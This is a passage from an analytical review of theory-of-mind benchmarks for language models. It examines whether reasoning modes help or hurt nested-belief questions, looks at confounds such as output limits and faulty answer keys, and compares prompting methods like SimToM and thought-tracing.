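| 2 | 0.529 | 0.421 | 0.546 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.379 | 0.246 | 0.379 | 0.579 |
| 4 | 0.367 | 0.208 | 0.404 | 0.446 |

Qwen3-32B gained most from thinking at third order, where its score rose by 20 points. This counts against the idea that thinking becomes harmful whenever a belief question is hard enough, because both models should then have done worse with it at the higher orders.

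The Hi-ToM scores with thinking off appear to mix answers to prompts that asked for a direct answer with answers to prompts that asked for written steps. Gong and colleagues reproduce one of the written-steps prompts in their appendix. On the direct prompts alone, Qwen3-32B scored 0.525 with thinking off, so thinking may improve on direct answering by closer to 15 points than nine. Hi-ToM's answer key also adds noise, because You and colleagues found that the two copies of a question have different official answers in 138 of 600 cases.

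### Longer traces and wrong answers

Gong and colleagues argue that reasoning models produce too much reasoning on questions about other minds, which they call "slow thinking collapse". On Hi-ToM, DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers cluster among its longest responses, with a large peak around 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Most of these long, wrong responses were to higher-order questions.

A hard question can make a model both write more and answer wrongly, so this correlation doesn't show that length caused the errors. To test for a causal effect, the researchers varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's models. On Hi-ToM, o3 scored 0.838 at the lowest effort and 0.693 at the highest. Effort made little difference on ToMATO and ToMBench.

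But an output limit in the experiments could produce the same results. Gong and colleagues allowed each model at most 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the setting. An English token averages a little over four characters, so the limit is roughly 8,000 or 9,000 characters, which is about where R1's errors peak. A model that reaches the limit in the middle of its trace never gives an answer, and its response would presumably count as wrong, so the limit alone would create a cluster of long, wrong responses.

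If the limit included o3's hidden reasoning, it could also explain the effort result, because higher effort would have used up the limit more often. Scores would fall most on Hi-ToM, whose fourth-order questions need the longest traces, and only slightly on the other two benchmarks. The prompts that asked for a step-by-step analysis would have made the problem worse, since a model in thinking mode might write that analysis after its trace and need room for both.

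The March 2026 version of the paper does not give the share of unfinished answers or say which models had a limit that the researchers couldn't adjust. Truncation could therefore explain part of the effect, perhaps a large part, but the published scores don't show how much. *OmniToM* shows why the share is worth reporting, since its audit found that up to 14.4% of Qwen3-8B's outputs were unusable on one task, while several other models had none.

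The link between trace length and error may not be due only to the limit. Kim and colleagues tested different reasoning models on a reworded ToMi and also found longer traces on the belief questions that the models got wrong. However, the difficulty of those questions could equally explain both the longer traces and the errors.

### Stopping the trace early

With open models, Gong and colleagues could intervene more directly. They let a Qwen3 model think for a set number of tokens, then inserted the marker that ends its trace, which forced it to answer. With a cap of 1,500 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 0.706 on Hi-ToM, compared with 0.481 when it thought without a cap and 0.558 when it didn't think at all. (Elsewhere the paper gives 1,000 tokens as this model's best cap.)

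On the overthinking account, the cap works because it stops the model before it abandons a correct answer. But the cap also guarantees an answer, which the 2,048-token general output limit does not. The results for Qwen3-32B suggest that this second effect matters. Its best cap on Hi-ToM was 2,000 tokens, only 48 below the output limit, so the cap would hardly shorten the reasoning trace but would make the model answer before it reached the limit.

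Whichever explanation is right, some reasoning clearly helped Qwen3-8B on Hi-ToM, where it scored about 15 points higher with capped thinking than with none. Capping helped less on ToMATO. Qwen3-32B's best capped score there was 0.728, slightly above its uncapped 0.714 but no better than the 0.732 it scored with thinking off. The best capped scores are also slightly inflated, because the researchers appear to have chosen each cap on the same questions they used to score it.

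Another intervention, Slow-to-Fast, targets repeated rechecking rather than length. Reasoning models often write "wait" when about to recheck something or change approach. When a model was about to write its third "wait", the program inserted an instruction to choose an answer by intuition. On Hi-ToM, this raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.481 to 0.557 and that of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model trained on R1's outputs, from 0.571 to 0.701. Qwen3-32B's score barely changed, from 0.680 to 0.682. The effects on ToMBench were negligible or slightly negative.

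For Qwen3-8B, limiting rechecking recovered only about a third as much performance as the token cap did. If repeated rechecking were the main problem, the two interventions should have helped by similar amounts. The difference is easier to explain if many of the model's answers were unfinished, because a trace can reach the output limit without containing three "waits".

Cutting traces short is less beneficial on problems outside theory of mind. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports an experiment that kept only the first part of each trace and added a cue to stop thinking and answer. Keeping three quarters of the trace barely reduced accuracy. With only a quarter, some wrong answers became right, but more than half of the right answers became wrong. Even then, the models used about 75% of the original number of tokens, so they must have written much more after the cue. Capping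 the trace therefore doesn't necessarily limit the reasoning, unless researchers also restrict what the model writes in its answer.

### Taking away the options

Gong and colleagues also removed Hi-ToM's 15 answer options and had the models name the location themselves. R1's score rose from 0.549 to 0.691. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.481 to 0.629 with thinking on, but fell from 0.557 to 0.510 with thinking off. On the same stories, thinking therefore lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about eight points with the options and raised it by about 12 without them.

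The researchers think that giving reasoning models options leads them to take a shortcut, going through the list for reasons to favour one location instead of working out what each character saw. In two traces the researchers compare, the model goes back and forth among the options when it has them and follows the story in order when it doesn't.

This is plausible, but a list of 15 options also gives a model more to write about. Without the list, more traces may have finished before the output limit. Separating the two explanations would require the length of the traces in both formats and the number that never reached an answer. The paper reports neither for this experiment.

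Gong and colleagues also tried hiding the options only while the model was thinking, a method they call Think-to-Match. It helped on Hi-ToM but not on the other two benchmarks, where a question can have many reasonable answers. In one ToMBench item, two girls are watching other children play and one smiles at the other. Without the options, the model guessed that the smile might be a signal to go to the park. That wasn't one of the options, which included suggesting they make new friends. The options help define a question like this, so reading them first isn't necessarily a shortcut.

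### Labelling beliefs with and without thinking

*OmniToM* asks models to list what each character in a story believes, then label every belief on seven dimensions, such as whether it is true, how the character acquired it and who else has access to the information. The researchers compared reasoning settings on 21 hand-annotated stories.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's labelling accuracy was about 93% with or without thinking, and the difference amounted to only one or two labels out of roughly 2,730. When it had to list the beliefs itself, its combined score for completeness and precision was 65.3 without thinking and 64.6 with it. GPT-5's labelling accuracy was 92.0% at low reasoning effort and 92.5% at medium.

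Gemini had little room to improve on the labelling task. Three human annotators all chose the same label only 92.4% of the time, so some of the remaining errors may be matters of judgement. It had far more room to improve at listing beliefs, but thinking didn't help there either. But the prompts broke each task into steps and included two worked examples, and the answer itself was a table of beliefs, so Gemini had a good deal of intermediate text to work from even with thinking off.

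### How thinking changes the meaning of "some"

A person who hears "some boys play" usually concludes that not all boys do. The sentence would still be true if every boy played, but a speaker who knew that would normally have said "all". Linguists call this inference about what the speaker believes an implicature. The word "or" has a similar one, since "tea or coffee" usually suggests not both.

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, studied how thinking affects these inferences in 40 open and seven closed reasoning models. For example, they told a model that someone had said "Some boys play" and asked if it would infer that the speaker thinks some boys don't. Agreeing indicates the pragmatic reading, and disagreeing the literal one. Neither is a mistake, so the experiment measures which reading a model chooses, not its accuracy.

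Some theories of human language understanding hold that drawing an implicature takes effort, so more thinking should produce more pragmatic readings, while others hold that people draw it by default and cancel it when they check the literal meaning, so more thinking could produce fewer. The table shows the change in Qwen3-8B's share of pragmatic readings, in percentage points, compared with thinking off.

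| Thinking allowed | "some" | "or" |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | +37.2 | +4.0 |
| 512 tokens | +5.1 | −15.2 |
| 1,024 tokens | −21.8 | −31.3 |
| Until the model stops by itself | −28.2 | −36.4 |

The model became more pragmatic with a little thinking but more literal with a lot. Full-length thinking significantly shifted 30 of the 40 open models towards literal readings of "some" or "or". GPT-5 shifted in the same direction when Kou and colleagues raised its reasoning effort. Four open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, became more pragmatic instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also became more pragmatic when it had to answer yes or no, but it became more literal when it had three options.

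An output limit is unlikely to have caused this, because the researchers allowed up to 8,192 tokens, four times as many as Gong and colleagues, and counted only responses in which the model committed to an option. To find where the interpretation changed, they also cut completed traces at different points and forced an answer at each one. Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic reading of "some" 35.8% of the time with an empty trace, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% with the full trace. In about two thirds of its traces, at least one early cut produced the pragmatic answer, while the full trace produced the literal one. A forced answer shows what the model would say if it had to stop there, not necessarily an interpretation it already holds, but the later text must have changed the answer.

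The same models often got better at other inferences about what a speaker means with thinking on. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 10.7 points on figurative language and by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers, such as replying "I wore gloves" when someone asks whether you left fingerprints. Thinking seems to have led the model to check what "some" and "or" strictly imply, and to draw more on context when the literal meaning didn't answer the question.

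Kou and colleagues also found that training can change a model's interpretation even when it writes no trace. The base version of OLMo-3, an open model, chose the pragmatic reading of "some" 75.6% of the time, and this fell to 39.7% after its developers trained it on examples of reasoning traces. In another model family the rate was higher after reasoning training, at 85.9% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B compared with 41.0% for its base model. Turning thinking off therefore doesn't restore the model as it was before reasoning training.

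### Which explanations survive

Gong and colleagues conclude that reasoning about minds differs fundamentally from formal reasoning. They argue that a model can check its intermediate steps in mathematics, whereas a long train of thought about someone's beliefs amplifies noise and drifts between perspectives. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats their finding and suggests that theory of mind depends on the structure of reasoning, not the quantity.

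The results across benchmarks don't fit this explanation well. Hi-ToM is the most formal of the three tests. Its answers follow from explicit rules about who was in the room and who believes whom, so a model can check each step against the story, yet the apparent collapse is most severe there. ToMBench includes emotions, hints and white lies, which are much harder to check, and the reasoning model did better in all five pairs.

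Thinking can also lower scores on non-social tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on the individual letters and symbols in a text, which have definite answers. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off than on, and thinking made no difference for Gemma4-31B on four tasks it had nearly mastered. But thinking can help greatly on hard belief questions. On fourth-order questions that You and colleagues designed to block shortcuts, four models averaged 60.5% with thinking on and 20% with direct answers, though the two figures may not cover the same story formats.

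If reasoning mainly makes a model more reliable, as de Haan and colleagues argue, thinking should add correct answers and lose few. Gong and colleagues' counts for Qwen3-32B on Hi-ToM support this for easy questions, where thinking lost none of the 233 order-zero answers that the model got right without it. At fourth order, thinking added 49 correct answers but lost 39 of the 97 that the model got right without it. Some of those 97 may have been lucky guesses or matches with a faulty answer key, and some of the losses may come from unfinished traces, so the counts don't refute the account. But unless one of those problems explains most of the losses, higher reliability can't fully explain the effect of thinking.

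Two explanations for the harm remain credible, and they apply to different results. The first is truncation, which closely fits the Hi-ToM results, including the length at which R1's errors cluster and the large gain from forcing an answer. Anyone with access to the models could test it by raising the output limit and counting the responses that still lack an answer. The second is that a model reaches one answer early and later replaces it. Kou and colleagues observed this directly for "some" and "or", and something similar may happen on belief questions, perhaps on ToMATO, where both Qwen3 models lost accuracy and R1's errors were less concentrated among long responses. To test this, researchers would have to apply Kou and colleagues' method to belief questions, cutting the traces at successive points and forcing an answer at each.

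## What the tests require: shortcuts, faulty labels and truly nested questions

Hi-ToM provides the strongest evidence that reasoning can make belief tracking worse, and the losses are largest on its higher-order questions. These losses are less informative than they could be, because most of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions don't require a model to keep four perspectives apart, and nearly half have two conflicting official answers.

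### Counting the events behind an answer

You and colleagues define effective order precisely enough for a program to calculate it. List the characters in a question from the outside in as *q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₖ. For "Where does Ben think Anna thinks the cake is?", *q*₁ is Ben and *q*₂ is Anna. The first *j* names form the prefix *p*ⱼ, so *p*₁ is Ben alone and *p*₂ is Ben followed by Anna. Now number the story's events in order of time, and let *s*ⱼ be the latest event that settles *p*ⱼ. The effective order *r* is the number of different events among these:

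*r* = |{*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ}|

A question with *r* = *k* has full effective order.

An event settles a one-name prefix if it determines what that character believes. It settles a longer prefix if the first character knows about the event and believes that the second does too, and so on for each further name.

In the cake story, Anna and Ben see the cake in the tin (event 1), Ben moves it to the fridge while Anna secretly watches (event 2), and Cara later moves it to the cupboard (event 3).

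| Question | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | Effective order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Anna think Ben thinks it is? | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Where does Ben think Anna thinks it is? | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If Anna instead stays, and she and Ben openly watch both moves together, event 3 determines both what Ben thinks and what Ben thinks Anna thinks. The effective order of the second question therefore falls from two to one, and its answer changes from the tin to the cupboard. Event 3 would also determine the answer to the fourth-order question "Where does Anna think Ben thinks Anna thinks Ben thinks it is?", so a model could answer it by ignoring the names and saying where the cake is.

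A question with an effective order of one isn't always trivial. To answer where Anna thinks Ben thinks the cake is in the original story, a model still has to account for both of them missing Cara's move. A model can also get a question with full effective order right by luck. If Cara had put the cake back in the tin, the question about what Ben thinks Anna thinks would still have an effective order of two, but a model that reported the cake's real location would answer it correctly. You et al. therefore count these coincidences separately.

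### Hi-ToM's higher-order questions

You and colleagues calculated the effective order of every Hi-ToM question from the program's record of what each character did. The table shows their results for the higher orders, each of which has 120 distinct questions. The last column is calculated from their count of conflicting answers.

| Order | Mean effective order | Full effective order | Answer matches a shallower belief or reality | Questions with conflicting official answers | Highest score for consistent answers |
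|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.40 | 40.0% | 66.7% | 35 | 85.4% |
| 3 | 1.68 | 9.2% | 79.2% | 48 | 80.0% |
| 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% | 85.0% | 55 | 77.1% |

Only three of the 120 fourth-order questions have an effective order of four, and 89 have an effective order of one or two. In 85% of the fourth-order questions, the right answer is also the object's real location or the answer to a shorter prefix of the question. A model following a single rule wouldn't necessarily score 85%, though, because each question has three shorter prefixes and the model would have to pick the right one.

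The way He and colleagues generated the questions explains why so few are deeply nested. In the simplest stories, five characters enter a room together and leave one at a time, and each may move the object before leaving. Everyone sees everything until they leave. The answer to a question is where the object was when the first of the characters it names left the room, regardless of the order in which it names them. That character can't know about later moves, and the ones still in the room know this.

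A fourth-order question about such a story has full effective order only if the characters left in the reverse of the order in which the question names them, and the object moved between each departure and the next. Only one of the 24 possible orders of four names matches the departures in this way. The program picked the names at random, so it rarely produced such a question. You et al. found none among the 75 fourth-order questions without relevant claims by the characters, and three among the 45 with such claims.

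Other benchmarks have the same problem even with only two layers. In ToMi, 36.2% of second-order questions have full effective order, compared with 6.6% of the second-order ExploreToM questions that You and colleagues checked, which were all about locations. In most of the ExploreToM questions that fell short, the two characters had witnessed different events, but the object had not moved in between. The problem also predates large language models. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018) introduced the story scripts that He and colleagues later adapted, and in two of its three story types, the first-order and second-order questions have the same answer.

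### Questions with two official answers

Hi-ToM has 138 questions, all at second order or above, that appear twice with conflicting official answers. A model that gives the same answer to both copies is marked wrong on at least one, so a consistent model can score at most 77.1% at fourth order and 88.5% over all five orders.

Gong and colleagues appear to have scored both copies, in which case even a perfect reasoner would have fallen well short of 100%. If their reasoning-effort experiment also used both copies, o3's score of 0.838 at the lowest effort was already close to the highest possible score.

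ToMi has faulty labels too. You et al. compared its official answers to second-order questions with those their own program derived from the stories. The answers agreed on all 550 questions marked as requiring theory of mind, but on only 68% of the other 1,448. Agreement was higher for ExploreToM, at 98.5%. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) and *Think Twice* (2023) both used corrected labels for ToMi's second-order questions, so ToMi scores from different papers may be based on different answer keys.

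### Rules that score well without tracking beliefs

A different kind of audit looks for simple rules that give the right answers. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (*From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, 2026) showed a language model a small sample of questions with their answers and asked it to propose such rules. They turned each rule into a short program and tested it on other questions. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat both random guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked for surface cues, such as the length of the options.

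Of the eight datasets, ExploreToM, FANToM, ToMi and Hi-ToM failed. OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM (a benchmark of video and text about several people) passed.

Some of these failures are more serious than others. One ToMi rule gives the object's last location whenever the question contains "really" or "now", and another gives its first location when the question mentions the beginning. Both are correct ways to answer questions about reality and memory, so they don't reveal a flaw in the belief questions. In FANToM, a model can be right 85% of the time about whether a person knows something by answering "yes" whenever that person's name appears in the shortened conversation. That is a real shortcut, but it would rarely let a model answer every question about a conversation correctly.

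For Hi-ToM, the rule is to say where the object was when the outermost character left. Zhong and colleagues report that this rule scores 95% overall and 99% on third- and fourth-order questions. Those scores can't hold for the full released benchmark, because a fixed rule gives both copies of a question the same answer and so can't exceed 88.5% overall or 77.1% at fourth order. Answering with the outermost character's own belief is guaranteed to be correct only when one event determines the belief at every layer, which is true of 26 of the 120 fourth-order questions.

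Zhong and colleagues may have tested the rule on a subset or another version of the data, or described it loosely. A similar rule, which gives the object's location when the first of the named characters left, is always right in the simplest stories. It requires no reasoning about nested beliefs, so adding names to the question makes it only slightly harder to apply.

Models don't necessarily use a shortcut just because one exists. On the four datasets that failed, the rules beat GPT-4o by more than ten points, so GPT-4o can't have been applying them reliably. Models may also take shortcuts that don't work. He et al. found that GPT-4's answer to a fourth-order question matched its answer to the first-order question about the same story 59.8% of the time, although the correct answers matched only 22.2% of the time. The first-order question is about the innermost character, so GPT-4 seems to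 have often reported that character's belief and ignored what the other characters believed about it.

Passing the audit doesn't guarantee that a benchmark mainly tests reasoning about beliefs. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o translate each story into a formal list of actions, used a program to work out the state of the world after each action, and gave GPT-4o the result. Its score rose from 61.4% with step-by-step prompting to 88.3% on MMToM-QA, and from 41.8% to 88.8% on MuMA-ToM. People score 82.5% and 93.5%, respectively.

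Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mostly measure how well a model parses a story and keeps track of events. This conclusion is largely convincing, but their program also recorded who had seen each object and heard each remark, so it did part of the belief tracking. In a sample of 40 remaining errors, 27 occurred even though the record of events was correct.

### Questions that need every layer

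You et al. built the HopToM benchmark to avoid these problems. They first designed the pattern of who knows what, then checked that each main question had full effective order, and only then wrote the stories. The benchmark has ten such patterns with ten variants each, and every variant comes as both a narrative and a dialogue. Each text has five main questions, one at each order from one to five, and four control questions, whose layers collapse or whose answers match a shallower belief. Models answer in free text.

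They tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table shows the models' average accuracy on the main questions, in per cent. The last column shows results from a small human study.

| Order | Direct answers | Prompted trace | Thinking on | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.5 | 90.3 | – | 58.3 |
| 2 | 44.6 | 62.0 | – | 31.7 |
| 3 | 43.6 | 49.8 | – | 58.3 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 39.3 | 60.5 | 6.7 |
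| 5 | 21.9 | 34.8 | 57.9 | 11.7 |
| Material | Narratives and dialogues | Narratives | Not specified | Three stories |

When the models answered directly, GPT-6 Sol, the strongest of the four, fell from 92.0% on first-order questions to 32.5% on fourth-order ones. The other three scored between 14.5% and 17.0% on the fourth-order questions.

The columns don't all cover the same material, but this is unlikely to explain the gains from reasoning. You and colleagues also give direct scores for the narratives alone, which average 39.7% over all five orders, only one point below the average for narratives and dialogues together. Prompted traces raise the narrative average to 55.2%. The gain is about 26 points for Gemini, 24 for Claude, nine for DeepSeek and fewer than three for GPT-6 Sol.

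Thinking raised the fourth-order score by at least 20 points, even if it was tested on only narratives or only dialogues. The direct average of 20.0% gives the two formats equal weight, so the average for either one can't exceed 40%.

Tests of two open models with thinking off provide more direct evidence that models benefit from shortcuts. The correct answer to a HopToM main question can still match a character's own belief, a shallower nested belief or reality. On second- to fifth-order main questions, Gemma 4 31B answered 64% correctly when there was such a match and 10% when there wasn't. Qwen3-32B scored 56% and 10%. At fourth order, three quarters of Gemma's wrong answers and half of Qwen's were the right answer to a shallower version of the question.

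HopToM's 1,000 main questions come from only ten patterns, so they amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent tests. Each successive layer also depends on an earlier event than the one before, so the deepest layer always depends on one of the story's earlier events. You and colleagues suggest that naming an early location might therefore help at fifth order, where GPT-6 Sol and Claude did slightly better than at fourth.

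When You et al. offered seven answer options instead of asking open-ended questions, Claude's score on the main narrative questions rose from 35.2% to 89.2%. Gemini gained 11 points, while GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek barely changed. Options can provide cues and let a model eliminate wrong answers, but it isn't clear why this would help Claude so much more than the others. Claude's low scores on open-ended questions are therefore weak evidence that it can't track nested beliefs.

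### How people do on nested questions

The human scores in the table are not a fair benchmark for the models. Twenty people answered questions about three of the stories without being able to reread them, whereas a model has the whole text in its input. The participants got only 58.3% of the first-order questions right, so many of their errors probably came from forgetting the story. At fourth order, they answered 6.7% of the main questions correctly (four of 60) but 41.7% of the controls, which suggests that people, like the models, do much better when a shallower belief gives the right answer.

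A larger study, in which participants could keep reading the story, supports this. In *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023) questioned earlier reports that most adults can handle four or five nested mental states. They showed that someone who followed only part of the chain would often still answer correctly. In one published question with nine levels, 14 of the 16 possible partial chains led to the right answer.

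They then wrote new stories in which most partial chains led to a wrong answer. On fifth-order questions with seven options, people scored 80% on the old stories and 17% on the new ones, where guessing would give about 14%. In a second experiment, accuracy on the new stories rose from 15% under ordinary conditions to 45% when the researchers offered a £10 bonus, encouraged people to take their time, and led up to each fifth-order question with simpler ones. Because all three changed at once, it's unclear which of them helped. Still, the result shows that people can answer such questions with enough effort and support, though few do so spontaneously.

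### What remains of the Hi-ToM result

In Gong and colleagues' comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, V3's entire lead came from the third- and fourth-order questions, which have the worst problems. R1 was slightly ahead on the other three orders combined.

| Order | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.508 |
| 3 | 0.633 | 0.292 |
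| 4 | 0.608 | 0.196 |

V3's scores are also suspiciously flat. They rose slightly from second to fourth order, while every other model in the comparison, with or without reasoning, lost between 14 and 31 points. Working through each layer of a question gives a model more chances to go wrong as layers are added. If V3 instead looked only for the first named character to leave, fourth-order questions would be hardly more difficult than second-order ones, which could explain its scores. This is an inference from V3's totals, and confirming it would require checking whether its errors cluster in stories where the shortcut fails, such as those with deceptive claims.

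Shortcuts alone can't explain why R1 fell behind. Where the official answer is right, a model that reasons correctly will reach it too, so a shortcut only helps other models match its score. The output limit is a likely cause of R1's lower score, but R1 may also have made real mistakes or lost marks for right answers because the answer key was wrong.

Results on Hi-ToM therefore can't show that reasoning fails on deeply nested beliefs, because the benchmark contains very few questions about them. On HopToM, which contains many, thinking helps substantially. The models that You and colleagues tested are newer than R1 and V3, so older or smaller reasoning models might not benefit as much. Testing Qwen3-32B on HopToM with thinking on would be useful, since Gong and colleagues ran it on Hi-ToM in both modes, but You and colleagues ran it on HopToM only with thinking off.

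Thinking lowered both Qwen3 models' scores on ToMATO. These losses are much smaller than R1's apparent drop on Hi-ToM, but they are better evidence that reasoning can sometimes hurt performance. ToMATO passed Zhong and colleagues' audit, and its questions stop at second order, so long traces are less likely to reach the output limit.

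## Writing beliefs down in a set format

Step-by-step prompts and thinking modes let the model choose what it writes. Several groups of researchers have instead specified what it should write, such as a list of what each character saw. If one kind of note raises scores and another doesn't, that indicates which part of the task a reasoning trace has to do.

### Knowing what Mary knows

For *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) had language models generate two-sentence stories and kept the 1,147 that all three annotators approved. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay or report it? If she pays, is that reasonable?

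The version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, covers 21 models. The table gives percentage scores for eight of them, the last five of which are reasoning models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
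| o3-mini | 85.4 | 66.8 | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Most of these models correctly answer that Mary is unaware of the mould, yet they often predict that she will report it. On the judgement question, many do far worse than chance because they call her decision to pay unreasonable, as if she had known. Reasoning models do better on average, but GPT-5 predicted behaviour slightly less accurately than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and setting o1 to high effort added only about a point to each of its two low scores.

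One of GPT-4o's answers shows how a trace can fail to help. In the scenario, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Prompted to think step by step, GPT-4o wrote that the toolbox held a dangerous snake, so the neighbour would worry about safety, and predicted that the neighbour would call animal control. The answer did not address whether the neighbour could know about the snake.

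Gu and colleagues then tried two ways of guiding three standard models. They either put the awareness question and the model's own answer back into the prompt, or added an instruction to think carefully about what each person is or isn't aware of. Each cell shows the behaviour score, then the judgement score.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 49.5, 15.3 | 58.2, 10.0 | 67.0, 24.9 |
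| "Step by step" | 62.8, 39.2 | 57.2, 35.2 | 77.2, 39.4 |
| Model's own awareness answer | 82.8, 42.2 | 89.5, 25.8 | 96.9, 84.1 |
| Step by step, about awareness | 87.4, 86.7 | 87.5, 79.9 | 92.7, 77.8 |
| Both of the last two | 93.5, 94.7 | 94.9, 90.7 | 96.9, 96.5 |

The reminder raised behaviour scores by 30 to 33 points, much as it did for Llama-3.1-8B in the tests by Saxena and colleagues. The models therefore had less trouble inferring what Mary knows than using it to answer a question that doesn't mention it.

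These gains may overstate the improvement because every main character in SimpleToM is unaware of the key fact. A prompt that just made models assume ignorance would raise all three scores, and step-by-step prompting had roughly that effect on GPT-4o in the reworded ToMi. Matching stories in which Mary has seen the mould would separate the two explanations. Gu and colleagues didn't test the reminders on reasoning models, so it isn't clear how much they would help GPT-5.

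### Hiding what a character missed

SimToM, introduced in *Think Twice*, removes information from the prompt instead of adding a reminder. It uses two prompts. The first gives the model the story and asks which events a character knows about. The second gives it only those events and the original question. In the Sally-Anne story, the second prompt omits the event where Anne moves the marble, so the model can answer as if the question were about where the marble is.

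On ToMi, GPT-4 scored 66.5% when it answered directly, 74.4% with a step-by-step prompt and 87.8% with SimToM. Variants tested on GPT-3.5 help to explain these differences. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy on false-belief questions, in per cent.

| Method | ToMi | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.3 | 41.0 |
| Step by step | 34.0 | 56.3 |
| General reasoning in one prompt, answer in the next | 31.8 | 37.3 |
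| List of known events and answer in the same prompt | 58.8 | 50.8 |
| SimToM | 81.0 | 70.5 |
| SimToM with three worked examples of filtering | 85.5 | 90.5 |
| SimToM with filtering by people | 96.0 | 96.0 |

SimToM works better than just splitting the work between two prompts or just listing the right events, because it removes the information the model should ignore from the input before the model answers. Using two prompts with general reasoning in the first gave very poor results. When GPT-3.5 listed the right events and answered within one prompt, the full story was still in its input, and it often gave the object's real location.

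When people did the filtering, GPT-3.5 answered almost every false-belief question correctly. Most of SimToM's remaining errors therefore came from the first step, working out what the character knew.

Newer models seem to gain less from SimToM on deeply nested questions. Over all 1,800 HopToM questions, including the controls, You et al. found that SimToM scored within two points of step-by-step prompting for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but five points lower for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 17 points lower for Gemini 3 Flash. The original SimToM filters the story for only one character, so a fifth-order question would still leave four layers to resolve in the second prompt.

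### Weighing guesses about a mind

Filtering works when a belief follows from what someone saw, but people also infer beliefs and goals from what others do. Kim and colleagues designed a procedure called thought-tracing to use both kinds of evidence. Its structure is based on sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical method that keeps a set of weighted guesses and updates them as new data arrive.

Suppose David is searching a room. He opens a cabinet, finds it empty and turns to the stove. A language model first separates David's actions from the rest of the text and notes what he perceived at each point. It then writes four hypotheses about what he is thinking, all with equal initial weight.

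At each later step, the model updates every hypothesis to fit what has happened since. If David has acted, it also rates how likely his action would be if the hypothesis were true, choosing from six options that run from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The program converts the ratings to numbers and divides each by their total:

*w*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ / (*ℓ*₁ + *ℓ*₂ + *ℓ*₃ + *ℓ*₄)

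Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the likelihood of the action under hypothesis *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the hypothesis's new weight. For example, likelihoods of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 become weights of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10.

If too few hypotheses carry most of the weight, the program resamples by drawing four from the current set. Heavier hypotheses are more likely to be drawn, so lighter ones tend to disappear. If the resampled hypotheses are nearly identical, the model paraphrases them. Finally, it summarises the weighted hypotheses at each step and inserts the summaries into the story. The model is not given the question during any of this.

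On the reworded ToMi, thought-tracing raised GPT-4o's average from 59.5% to 76%, while a step-by-step prompt raised it to 67%. With thought-tracing, GPT-4o's true-belief score fell, but Llama 3.3 70B improved on both kinds of question, from 44.5% to 62% on false beliefs and from 70% to 80.5% on true ones. Llama's improvement, at least, was therefore not due only to assuming more often that characters are mistaken.

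Most of the benefit on ToMi came from noting what the character perceived, the simplest part of the procedure. When Kim and colleagues removed these notes, the averages of the three models they tested fell by 13 to 20 points. When they gave every hypothesis equal weight instead, the averages fell by only two to four. Rating the hypotheses mattered more for the object searches in MMToM-QA. On those, equal weights lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by nine points, while removing the perception notes lowered it by two.

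### Perspectives within perspectives

Two other methods are designed for nested questions. The first, *TimeToM* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), has the model number the story's sentences and list which ones each character is aware of. A solver then finds the sentences that the characters in the question have in common. If John is aware of sentences one to seven and Bob of one to five, "Where does John think Bob will look?" becomes "Where will Bob look?", judged by sentences one to five. The model gets this reformulated question as feedback on its first answer and answers again. GPT-4 scored 94.5% on ToMi's second-order questions with this method, compared with 75.8% with SimToM.

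The cake story shows a weakness in the solver, which relies on the events two people both know about without checking whether each knows that the other knows. Anna and Ben both saw the cake in the tin, and both know that Ben moved it to the fridge. These shared events are the same whichever of them the question names first, so the solver answers "the fridge" to both second-order questions. But Ben doesn't know that Anna was watching, so he thinks she still believes the cake is in the tin.

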